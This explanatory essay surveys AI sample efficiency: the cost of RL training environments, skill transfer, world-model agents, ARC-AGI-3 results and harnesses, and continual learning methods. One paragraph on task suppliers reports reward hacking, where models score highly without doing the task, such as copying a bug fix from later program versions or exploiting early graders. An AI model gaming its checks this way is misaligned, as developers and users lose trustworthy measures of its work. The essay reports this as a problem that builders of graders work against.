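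It is less clear how much more computation further gains will require. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord uses benchmark results for OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate that 10,000 times more computation for reinforcement learning helps about as much as 100 times more computation when the model answers. He thinks companies could afford such increases only because they started with very little computation for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that this estimate is based on limited data and that the cost of reaching a given capability falls quickly.

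### The people who supply the practice

AI companies buy example solutions from experts, which get a model to the point where it sometimes succeeds. Experts also write rubrics, which another model uses to grade attempts at work that a simple program can't check. Patel mentions job adverts for people to convert old documents into polished Word files, draft securities filings and write up market research. He says the industry earns billions of dollars a year and will soon earn tens of billions.

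Many tasks also need an environment, an imitation of a program or website in which the model can click, type and make mistakes. Barber and Denain describe copies of Airbnb, Excel and the Bloomberg terminal, which financial analysts use. In the Excel copy, a task might be to make a table of revenue by region from raw sales data, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution. One copy can support hundreds of tasks. Most of the prices below come from their interviews:

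| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, and rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| Good copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Computation for training on one task | about $2,400 |

The website price comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, and the computation estimate comes from Mechanize, a company that builds environments. Barber and Denain also cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. Training on them would cost between $1.2 billion and $12 billion by Mechanize's estimate. Training on a task therefore usually costs more than buying it, and a company that saves money by buying badly made tasks may waste more on computation.

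Interviewees worried most about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might look through later versions of the program and copy the fix. Capable models can usually exploit the first version of a grader, and one founder said it takes "many many iterations" to make graders robust. Managing experts is also harder than finding them. One researcher asked how a company can be sure that its contractors aren't having a language model write the tasks.

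### Do the skills carry over to other tasks?

If practice on one kind of task improved performance on many others, developers would need far fewer tasks. The published evidence suggests that the gains are fairly narrow, but that evidence is mostly opinion and analogy.

Ord's essay argues that reinforcement learning makes a system very good at whatever developers train it for but gives it much less breadth than pretraining does. He points out that training a DeepMind program on one Atari game usually made it harder for the program to learn another. DeepMind also had a program that played Go better than any person but couldn't play noughts and crosses against a child. Neither program had anything like a language model's pretraining, so these examples are weak evidence about what happens when a model has already learned a lot about both tasks.

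People in the industry have more relevant experience, but they also have things to sell. One founder of a company that makes training environments told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make, but that training on them doesn't transfer as well to other abilities. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* goes further, claiming that training on one kind of task leaves performance on others unchanged or slightly worse. It adds that pretraining doesn't generalise far either, and only seems to because text covers nearly every subject. The essay gives no experiment to support this.

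Patel asks how models can win programming contests and still leave obvious bugs in ordinary software. He suggests that a model can pass a test either by thinking the problem through or by matching it to a familiar trick. The trick turns up more often in the early rollouts, and both earn the same score. Training then makes the trick more common until the model rarely uses the more general method.

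A model's ability doesn't always differ much between subjects. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 170 on its mathematics index and 164 on its software engineering index, where Claude Fable 5.1 led with 167. These scores are weak evidence about transfer, because we don't know how much OpenAI trained Astra on each subject. A proper test would train several copies of one pretrained model, each on a single subject such as mathematics or spreadsheets, and then test every copy on all the subjects. Testing the original model too would show what each copy had gained or lost.

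### Practising inside a learned simulator

People learn a lot from an attempt besides whether it worked. Patel gives the example of an entrepreneur starting a second company. Whether her first company survived is a single bit of information, and little of her useful experience comes from it. She has also seen how customers, employees and investors behave, and can use that to predict what will happen next time.

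A program can do something similar by learning a world model, a simulator of its environment. Because it learns to predict the result of each action, it can learn from every step, even when the attempt fails. It can then try actions in the simulator and save its real attempts for checking the predictions.

Before each move in an Atari game, EfficientZero V2 (2024) picks a few candidate actions, uses its world model to predict their consequences several steps ahead, and devotes more of its search to the promising ones. It then trains itself to prefer the moves that the search favoured. It also goes back over old games with its latest world model, so it keeps learning from the same hour of play as it improves.

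With about two hours of play per game, EfficientZero V2 reached a mean score of 2.43 and a median of 1.29 over 26 games, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the human reference score is 1. The mean is much higher than the median because the program scored extremely high in a few games. It beat the human score in only 15 of the 26.

| Game | EfficientZero V2 | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Climber | 112,000 | 36,000 |
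| Asterix | 62,000 | 8,500 |
| Demon Attack | 23,000 | 2,000 |
| Alien | 1,500 | 7,100 |
| Seaquest | 2,000 | 42,000 |
| Private Eye | 100 | 70,000 |

The program does best in games that reward quick reactions and give points constantly. People still do better in games where points are rare or the player has to explore a large maze. In nine of the games, the human score was higher than the score of every deep reinforcement learning program in the comparison. A world model can't help the program much in planning towards a reward it has never found, while a person can often guess what the game's designer intended.

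The original EfficientZero (2021) had already come close to the scores of DQN, the 2015 program, with 500 times less play. It needed more computation for each hour of play, taking about seven hours on four graphics chips to learn from two hours of a game.

Dreamer 4 (2025), by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, learned to play Minecraft without playing the real game during training. It learned a simulator of the game from 2,500 hours of video recorded by paid players, along with their mouse movements and key presses. Labels in the recordings marked events such as collecting an item, and these served as rewards. It then practised only inside its simulator. When the researchers put it in the real game, it became the first program to obtain diamonds after learning only from recordings. Obtaining a diamond takes thousands of actions in the right order, though being the first to get one is a much lower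 standard than getting one reliably. Dreamer 4 did much better than earlier programs that had used 100 times more data.

In a smaller experiment, the simulator trained on all 2,500 hours of video but had mouse and keyboard records for only 100 of them, and it still learned most of how actions change the game. This may be the most useful result for other fields, because video without such records is much easier to collect. A robot might learn how objects behave from ordinary video and need only a modest amount of its own experience.

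Dreamer 4 was trained on 2,500 hours of recorded play, which is 125 times as much as a human newcomer would need to find a diamond if we assume that takes 20 hours. But the newcomer starts with relevant knowledge, such as what a pickaxe is for.

Adding simulated experience to a program's real experience doesn't always help it learn. *Stealing That Free Lunch* examined programs that use this method on control tasks. The programs did well on one standard set of tasks, but their performance could drop sharply on another set, even though the tasks were similar and used the same physics engine. Recent techniques meant to fix the problem didn't help consistently.

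### Is imagined practice still practice?

Byrnes objects to calling such programs efficient learners. In 2021, he compared EfficientZero to someone who plays a chess program for 15 minutes to learn the rules, then sits in a chair for 8,000 years, playing against himself in his head. It would be odd to say this person became good at chess in 15 minutes.

One reply was that people may do the same without noticing, for example when they dream about a game they have been playing. Byrnes doubts that much of this happens unconsciously. He also argues that people mostly stop paying attention to their surroundings while they imagine or remember things. Their mental practice therefore has to fit into the same lifetime as everything else they do, while a computer can add as much simulated practice as its owner will pay for.

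That matters for comparing machines with brains, but the amount of real experience an AI system needs matters more for where companies can use it. Byrnes accepts that imagined practice is valuable in robotics, where real trials cost far more than simulated ones.

Real experience also limits what a program can simulate. If nobody captures a pawn *en passant* during the 15 minutes of chess, the learner's world model won't include the rule, and 8,000 years of practice in that model won't reveal it. EfficientZero keeps returning to the real game, so it may discover what its world model left out. Dreamer 4 couldn't do this, so it depended on the recordings to include everything important.

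### World models for language-model agents

Language-model agents have hardly used this method. They train in simulators, but programmers write most of these by hand, and the usual training methods don't have the agent plan inside a model it has learned. The main exception is simulated people. Moonshot AI generated training examples for Kimi K2 with simulated users, and Google had a medical model practise in simulated consultations. By 2026, no company had publicly shown a learned world model broad enough for a general-purpose agent to practise in.

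For many tasks, there is little reason to build a learned simulator. For example, running a program shows exactly what it does, and usually takes less compute than having a large neural network predict the result. Learned simulators would be more useful where each real attempt is slow, such as a week-long experiment, or where mistakes hurt someone.

A pretrained language model can already predict many consequences of actions, such as what will probably happen if someone deletes a file or insults a customer. But the same parameters that produce these predictions also determine the model's actions, so training it to act better can distort its predictions. A separate world model would avoid that problem, but for most jobs nobody has yet recorded enough of the work to train one.

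## How quickly do trained models learn an unfamiliar task?

In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra learned and finished a set of unfamiliar computer games in about half as many moves as a typical person who solved them. Six months earlier, no leading model had scored above 0.5% on the same benchmark, ARC-AGI-3. Part of the improvement came from letting models remember what they had already worked out. The games are short and follow fixed rules. Published results on material closer to ordinary work are less impressive.

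This is a test of in-context learning, because Astra learns each game only from the record of play in its input.

### How a model learns from its input

Language models adapt to their input through their attention layers. For every token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens, then averages their values, giving more weight to the closest matches. Leaving out a scaling factor, the calculation is

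$$\text{output} = \sum_i w_i v_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{q\cdot k_i}}{\sum_j e^{q\cdot k_j}}$$

The parameters that produce *q*, *k* and *v* stay fixed, but the output depends on the input text, so an example near the start can change how the model processes a question near the end.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple mechanism for learning from the input. In small models, some parts of the attention layers find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it then will follow it again. If a made-up dictionary in the input pairs "river" with "tomba", this mechanism is enough to produce "tomba" when "river" appears again. The paper's evidence that the mechanism also explains most in-context learning in large models was indirect.

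A more ambitious claim is that attention imitates gradient descent, the method by which training adjusts a network's parameters. Suppose a program has to fit *y* = *wx* to two examples, (1, 3) and (2, 6). If it starts from *w* = 0 and takes one step of size *η* to reduce half the squared error, its prediction for a new *x* is

$$\hat{y} = \eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i\,x)$$

With *η* = 0.2, *w* becomes 3, which correctly predicts 12 for *x* = 4. An attention layer can compute the same sum without changing any parameters if it uses the new *x* as the query, the old *x*s as keys and the *y*s as values, and skips the exponential weighting. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) found that small transformers trained on problems like this one behave much as the formula predicts.

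Researchers dispute whether language models do this with ordinary text. The sum above doesn't depend on the order of the examples, but a language model's answers often do. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) raise this and other objections in *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* The claim is probably best understood as a proof that attention can carry out a real learning procedure, with little evidence that it carries out this one in large models.

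### Games without instructions

Chollet's original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, no longer distinguish people from AI models. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on them in July 2026 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set from 2025. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the third version, reports that models still do poorly on the first set if they have to answer without reasoning first. Adapting to a new puzzle seems to require computation while answering, as well as a good pretrained model.

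The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, built ARC-AGI-3 from games because puzzle solvers get all the relevant examples, while players have to find them. Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and the option to click a cell, and nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. The game waits for each move, so quick reactions don't help.

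The designers left letters, numbers and recognisable objects such as keys and flowers out of the ARC-AGI-3 games. People relied heavily on such cues in the experiment by Dubey and colleagues. Players can still use their prior knowledge that objects persist, that things fall or bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. The games also have to differ from one another. The designers treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as the two separate solutions together.

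The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers checked that random play would not beat the later levels even in a million steps, so blind search rarely gets past the first level.

### How the score uses human moves

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. For each level, they ranked the people who completed it by number of actions and took the upper-median player as the baseline, for example the third best of five.

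*VISTA* (2026) describes the official scorer. If the baseline player took *h* actions on a level and the AI took *a*, the AI's score for completing the level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

An unfinished level scores zero. (The *ARC-AGI-3* paper prints the square outside the bracket, which would allow a score of 132%, but its text gives the maximum as 115%.) The second level counts twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. Here is an invented game with five levels:

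| Level | Human actions | AI actions | Level score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 30 | 25 | 1.15 (cut from 1.44) | 3 | 3.45 |
| 4 | 40 | 100 | 0.16 | 4 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 50 | not finished | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 5.59 and the weights to 15, so the AI scores 37%. An AI that completes only the first four of the five levels can score at most 10/15, or 67%, however efficiently it completes them.

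Because the ratio of actions is squared, the score falls faster than sample efficiency does. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline player scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many would score 1%. In official runs, the second AI wouldn't get that 1%, because the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human median number of actions on a level.

Very low scores are therefore a poor measure of how far behind a model is. *Schema* (2026) counts 183 levels in the 25 public games, or about seven per game. In a seven-level game, the introductory level is worth 1/28 of the game's total score. A model that finished only that level, at human speed, in one game out of seven would average 0.5%. Its score would be the same whether it had almost understood the other games or had not understood them at all.

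The "100%" that the foundation reports for people means that at least one person solved each game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

### From 0.5% to 99.9%

The foundation tests leading models on 55 hidden games, which are harder than the public ones and use different mechanics.

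| Month in 2026 | Model | Score on the hidden games |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

A harness is the program that connects a model to the game and controls how much of the past the model can see. The first four rows use the Standard harness, so the like-for-like rise is from 0.5% to 62.7%.

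With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize found that leading models tend to either misunderstand a game or understand it and then play about as efficiently as a person. It had expected models to keep needing many more actions than people even after they could solve the games.

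Astra needed less experience than people did, but its thinking doesn't count as an action, however long it takes. It was also a far more expensive way to finish a game. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

The latest results are from the foundation's yearly contest, whose entrants must work offline with limited computing power. On 4 December 2026, the foundation announced the first winner of its grand prize for ARC-AGI-2. The winner scored 91.25%, compared with 24% for the best entry a year earlier. On ARC-AGI-3, the top two teams finished 1.4 points apart and more than 11 points ahead of a team from NVIDIA, according to the runner-up's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*.

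### How much of the rise is memory

GPT-5.6 Sol's low score in July puzzled OpenAI, because the same model had beaten commercial video games. OpenAI's researchers found that the Standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and short notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record could hold about 42 frames.

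OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it generated a sixth as many tokens.

The Provider Adapter gives Astra the same two features. Memory matters a great deal, but it can't explain the whole rise, because Astra did much better than the older model both with and without it. With memory, the older model scored 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra scored 99.9% on the harder hidden ones. Without memory, the older model scored 7.8% on the hidden games and Astra scored 62.7%.

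ARC Prize also tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much it thinks before acting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did far better with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. With no reasoning effort, the adapter raises the score by more than 60 points (bottom row). If Astra does no private reasoning at that level, the adapter has none to preserve, so most of the gain would have to come from the way the adapter handles the record of the game.

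For sample efficiency, the adapter score is the fairer one to compare with people. The human testers remembered what they had learned a minute earlier, and a player who forgets a rule needs more actions to rediscover it. The foundation prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies because it gives every model the same plain interface, which the foundation thinks a truly general system should be able to handle.

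This memory helps only within one game. Carrying lessons into later games would take a saved record or lasting changes to the model's parameters.

### Models that write their own simulators

Some agents make fewer real moves by building a small world model of each game as a computer program. ARC Prize watched Astra play a maze game with guards in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets models run code. Astra first wrote a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and one for predicting the guards' patrols. Another program compared these predictions with what happened in the game. Once the predictions were right, Astra could search for a solution in its own code without making a move in the game.

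Similar harnesses do very well on the public games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists one, Tycho, with a score of 100% at a cost of $2,986. Tycho keeps a single growing conversation for each game and can have a second agent build and test a simulator. Developers report these scores themselves, and anyone can study the public games in advance, so the 100% isn't evidence of how well Tycho would do on unfamiliar games.

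This program does the same job as the learned simulators in EfficientZero and Dreamer 4, but it needs far less experience because a few lines of code can describe a rule that a neural network would have to learn from thousands of frames. It works well here because the games have exact rules and no randomness. Such a program would be much harder to write for a negotiation or a hospital ward.

### Did the models practise on similar games?

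The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that training on similar puzzles undermined the two earlier benchmarks. A developer can have a model invent millions of these puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked. The test puzzles are then no longer unfamiliar, even if the model has never seen those exact puzzles. As evidence, the paper cites a run in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the cells by the colours that ARC uses, even though the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC.

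A company could do the same with games. The 25 public ones are free to play, and ARC Prize had recorded more than a million plays by the time it published *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI was studying its models' failures on the benchmark a month before Astra's release, and outsiders can't check what was in Astra's training data.

There are good reasons to doubt that practice explains everything. The foundation deliberately made the hidden games unlike the public ones, and strategies built for particular games have transferred badly. For example, a harness from Duke University, developed on three of the games, raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. To get Astra through 55 hidden games, practice would need to have taught it something general, such as trying each control once and noting what changes.

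A person who has played many puzzle games has learned the same habits, and we would still say that this person learns new games quickly. But the score may not predict how fast a model will learn a job, because habits from grid games may not help there.

Better perception may also have contributed. People look at a picture, while the models receive the grid as text and have to work out which cells form an object. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that ARC-AGI-3 scores depend more on perception than on planning. The benchmark's designers disagree and point out that Opus 4.6 could read the same text well enough to score 97.1% with the right strategy. If perception was the main obstacle, some of the rise in 2026 came from models reading the grids correctly for the first time rather than learning faster.

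### Fewer moves don't always mean faster learning

A player uses some actions to find out how a game works and others to carry out a solution, and the benchmark counts both together. Suppose a person takes 15 actions to explore a level and then 35 to solve it clumsily, while an AI takes 15 to explore it and 20 to solve it perfectly. The AI used 30% fewer actions overall but didn't learn any faster.

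The human testers also had little reason to limit their actions. The foundation paid them a fee for the session and $5 for each game they solved, regardless of how many actions they took. Pressing a key takes a person almost no time, while stopping to think uses up some of the 90 minutes. Astra's score, however, depends on how many actions it takes and not on how long it thinks. People paid to use as few actions as possible would probably do better than the baseline, so the claim that Astra needs half as much experience as a person is likely too strong.

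Records of players' thoughts could help researchers separate exploring from solving. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) presents a dataset of people thinking aloud as they play ARC-AGI-3 games, with their remarks matched to their actions. Researchers could use it to find the move at which a person works out the rules, and look for the same point in a model's notes.

### Learning from books and manuals

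Most jobs involve learning from written material as well as from trial and error. Tanzer and colleagues tested this in *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023). They chose Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web, and gave models a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences. One person studied the same materials. The scores measure how closely the letters of each translation match a reference, on a scale from 0 to 100:

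| Direction | Best model, 2023 | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Kalamang to English | 44.7 | 51.6 |
| English to Kalamang | 45.8 | 57.0 |

Learning to translate Kalamang from a book comes close to an ideal comparison between people and models, since both studied the same material and took the same test. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could fit the whole book in its context window, translated into Kalamang about as well as the person did. The human baseline is a single learner, though, so we don't know how well a typical person would do.

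The model may also have learned less from the book than its score suggests. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock et al., 2024) found that nearly all the benefit came from the translated example sentences. The grammar explanations, which make up most of the book, hardly helped.

*CL-bench* (Dou et al., 2026) covers a wider range of material. Its 1,899 tasks depend on 500 long documents containing knowledge that is unlikely to be in a model's training data, such as the laws of an invented country. When it came out in February, the ten models tested solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Those models are older than Opus 5 and Astra, and the headline results don't include a human score.

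An answer passes only if it meets every requirement, and tasks have about 17 requirements on average. A model that met each requirement 92% of the time, independently, would solve only about 24% of the tasks. Failures probably cluster, so the true rate per requirement is likely lower than 92%. Still, GPT-5.1 may have learned most of what the documents said but applied it too unreliably to pass.

Reading one document also seems to give a model a shallower grasp of a subject than pretraining does. Forethought argues that today's models understand the transformer so well because they trained on millions of tutorials, discussions and programs that use it, and that the original paper alone would have taught them far less. On this view, a model will be weaker with any technique too new to have been written about much, even if the input describes it well.

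### Better learners or better prepared?

Newer models need fewer steps to learn these games than models did in March. In OpenAI's announcement of Astra, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation calls this a step change in how efficiently the model learns. But a model also needs fewer steps if it starts with more relevant knowledge. The published results aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart, and both are probably partly right.

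We could tell them apart by following a model for longer. As with the head starts that Tucker and colleagues describe, extra knowledge saves a fixed amount of experience, while a better way of learning saves a constant proportion. In this invented example, the table gives the actions needed to reach three levels of skill at one long game:

| Skill | Older model | Newer model with a head start worth 60 actions | Newer model that learns 2.5 times as fast |
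|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Intermediate | 200 | 140 | 80 |
| Expert | 400 | 340 | 160 |

The two newer models would get the same score on a test that stopped at beginner level. ARC-AGI-3 is such a test, because people who solve one of its games typically need only about eight minutes.

Researchers could also make prior knowledge useless, as Dubey and colleagues did with people. They could make a second version of a new game in which objects pass through walls, fall upwards or vanish when nobody is looking at them, but the solution is equally long. Both the older and the newer model would play both versions with their memories intact. If the newer model's advantage disappeared in the strange version, most of that advantage would come from prior knowledge. If the advantage remained, the newer model would probably also learn faster in jobs that look nothing like its training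 data.

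## Can a model keep what it learns and share it with its copies?

Developers can make a trained model keep what it learns during use, but lasting changes to its parameters often take hundreds or thousands of examples and can damage what it already knows. Pooling the experience of many copies works well when they all practise the same skill. It helps much less with knowledge specific to one workplace, which is much of what a new employee learns in the first months.

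Researchers call the goal continual learning: lasting improvement from experience after deployment, without losing earlier skills.

### Why the lesson ends with the session

A model stores what it learns from its input in the keys and values that its attention layers compute for each token. The KV cache holds these temporarily. Once the session ends and the cache is cleared, the next session starts from the same parameters as before.

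Keeping the cache forever would take a lot of memory. Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), calculates that Meta's Llama 3 70B adds 320 kilobytes to the cache for every token. The model's parameters hold only 0.075 bits for each token of its training text, about 35 million times less.

Suppose an employee hears and reads 2,000 words an hour for 1,000 working hours, or about six months. That is 2.7 million tokens, and the cache would take about 850 gigabytes, six times as much as the model. Patel estimates that an hour of video is around a million tokens, so also storing what the employee saw would take 320 terabytes. Newer designs store less per token, but the cache still grows with every hour of experience.

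### Notes that the model can look up

The usual workaround is to save text. At the end of a session, the model writes a summary, and a program stores it in a database. In a later session, the program searches the database for relevant passages and adds them to the input. Claude remembers its users this way, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article from the AI news site Transformer. Retrieval-augmented generation is a similar method that searches a company's documents or the web for material to add to the input.

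Good notes can help a model a great deal. Summaries and saved reasoning nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games, but those notes only had to last for one game.

The main weakness is that a summary leaves things out. Patel (2025) complains that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, often undid an improvement they had worked out together because the summary didn't include the reason for it. A comment in the program explaining the improvement might prevent that, but some skills are much harder to write down. Patel imagines teaching the saxophone by letting each student make one attempt, then giving written advice to the next student. He says no student will play well on the first try, however good the advice becomes.

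### How many examples does fine-tuning need?

Fine-tuning puts the lesson into the parameters, but it needs examples of the task with the right answers.

Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured how many examples fine-tuning takes. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 30 tasks from fields such as law, medicine and finance, using between 50 and 5,000 examples. On some tasks the model matched people after a few dozen examples. On others it hardly improved until it had many more, and then improved sharply. Performance usually levelled off before 2,500 to 5,000 examples. The model's score before fine-tuning was a poor predictor of how many examples it would need.

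A worker who corrects an AI system ten times a day would produce 50 examples in a week and 2,500 in a working year. Most of these tasks were simple, such as sorting texts into categories or giving short answers to questions. A job contains many such tasks along with others that have no single right answer, so we can't infer from these figures how many examples a whole job would need.

Je and Raffel could partly predict the number from how well the examples agree. Training turns each example into a gradient, a list of numbers giving the direction in which to change the parameters. For two examples with gradients *g*<sub>1</sub> and *g*<sub>2</sub>, the agreement is

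$$\cos(g_1,g_2)=\frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{|g_1|\,|g_2|}$$

which runs from −1 to 1. The gradients (2, 1) and (1, 2) score 0.8, so a change that helps with one example also helps with the other. The gradients (2, 1) and (−1, −2) score −0.8 and largely cancel out. Tasks whose examples agreed more tended to need fewer of them. Using 32 labelled examples from among those the model was least sure about, Je and Raffel predicted a task's overall sample efficiency with an average error of 8.6%.

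### Forgetting and replay

Fine-tuning can also erase earlier skills. It changes parameters that already help store those skills, so training only on new material can overwrite them. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago. Transformer reports some evidence that it is worse in larger language models.

One way to limit the damage is to leave the original parameters unchanged. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) does this by training a small set of additional parameters. Each customer can have a separate set, and removing it restores the original model. LoRA works for modest adjustments but works less well for large new skills.

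Another method, replay, mixes general text like that used in pretraining into the fine-tuning data. Developers normally do this to protect old skills, but Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that it can also help a model learn new ones. They trained networks with 150 million parameters on web text and then on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instruction-following. Mixing web text into the second stage improved sample efficiency by a factor of 1.09 to 1.87. At the upper end, ordinary fine-tuning would have needed 1.87 times as much of the new material to reach the same error. Kotha and Liang kept the total amount of training the same by shortening the first stage.

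Changing how the two stages fit together produced an even larger saving. Fine-tuning normally starts after the size of the parameter adjustments has been reduced almost to zero at the end of pretraining. Kotha and Liang instead ran both stages as one continuous process and reduced the adjustments only at the end. This raised sample efficiency by 2.8 to 9.9 times without replay, and adding replay raised it by up to another 2.06 times. A customer who receives a finished model can't make this change, so Kotha and Liang ask developers to release versions from before the reduction.

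Replay also helped finished models with 8 billion parameters. It improved their success at navigating websites by up to 4.5% and their accuracy on questions in Basque by 2%. Meta hasn't released the text it used to pretrain these models, but replaying similar public text was good enough. Replay adds computation if the developer still wants to train on all the new material. For example, a mixture that is half replay takes twice as many training steps.

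### Restating a small collection

Fine-tuning usually needs worked examples, but much of a company's knowledge is in manuals and reports. A developer can have a model rewrite each document in many forms, such as questions, summaries and explanations of how it relates to other documents. The developer then continues pretraining on the originals and the rewrites, preferably with some replay. Training on a fact in many forms should help the model use it in situations the original document doesn't mention.

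Experiments by Kim and colleagues give a rough idea of the benefit: their best rewriting method helped as much as having 1.80 times as much real text. But their networks learned from scratch, and a model that already knows the basics of a subject might gain more or less from a rewritten manual.

Rewriting can also multiply mistakes. If the model misreads the safe pressure for a boiler, it may repeat the wrong figure in dozens of convincing documents. It can also leave out details it doesn't recognise as important, and a specialist's manual is likely to contain many of those.

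### Training a model to work without its notes

A newer method, on-policy self-distillation, tries to copy what a model has learned in context into its parameters. It works like this:

1. Take two copies of the model. Give the teacher the task and the useful context, such as the record of a long session. Give the student only the task.
2. Have the student attempt the task.
3. At each token of the attempt, compare the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to every possible next token.
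4. Adjust the student's parameters to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

A common measure of the difference at each token is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\sum_v p_S(v)\,\ln\frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)}$$

where *p*<sub>S</sub>(*v*) and *p*<sub>T</sub>(*v*) are the probabilities that the student and teacher give to token *v*. Suppose a model is writing a date for a client who puts the day first. The teacher has seen the client's letters and gives the day-first version 90%, while the student gives it 20%. If these are the only two options, the difference is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.9), or about 1.36. Once the student gives the day-first version 85%, the difference is only 0.01. Where the two already agree it is zero, so training has little reason to change unrelated behaviour.

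*On-Policy Distillation*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains how this training combines advantages of two older methods. Ordinary fine-tuning gives feedback on every token, but on answers that someone else wrote. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own attempts but gives very little feedback on them. On-policy distillation gives feedback on every token of the model's own attempts. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, note that reinforcement learning can reduce forgetting but needs an explicit reward, which is often unavailable. Self-distillation uses the teacher's predictions instead of a reward.

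Patel thinks this suits learning on the job better than training a model to predict the full record of a session. He says people improve by keeping a few useful insights from a day's work and don't need to recall every minute of it.

The method can lower the student's performance when the teacher has too much extra information. In tests on five reasoning models, it reduced students' scores on competition mathematics by up to 17% in relative terms. Scores fell further when the student lacked more of the teacher's information and when the models reasoned at length. This is probably because a teacher that has seen the solution has no need to consider alternatives, so the student learns to answer with the same confidence without having the information that justified it.

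Self-distillation also can't correct the teacher. If the model drew the wrong conclusion from a week's work, distillation makes that conclusion permanent.

### Is this what keeps AI from replacing office workers?

In June 2025, Patel argued that the lack of continual learning was the main reason large companies weren't using language models to transform their work. He had spent over a hundred hours building tools that used the models to edit transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated the models five out of ten on these tasks, even though the tasks are short and done entirely in language. A human editor might start out no better, but would notice mistakes, learn what the audience likes and be much more useful after six months. A model could learn his preferences during a session, but he had to teach it again the next day.

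He predicted that if AI progress stopped at that point, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, even if companies collected more data on office work. He estimated a 50% chance that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person.

Patel expected solving this problem to have enormous effects. Copies of one model could work throughout the economy, learn as people do and combine what they learned, so a single AI would in effect be learning every job at once. He thought it might soon become superintelligent without further algorithmic progress.

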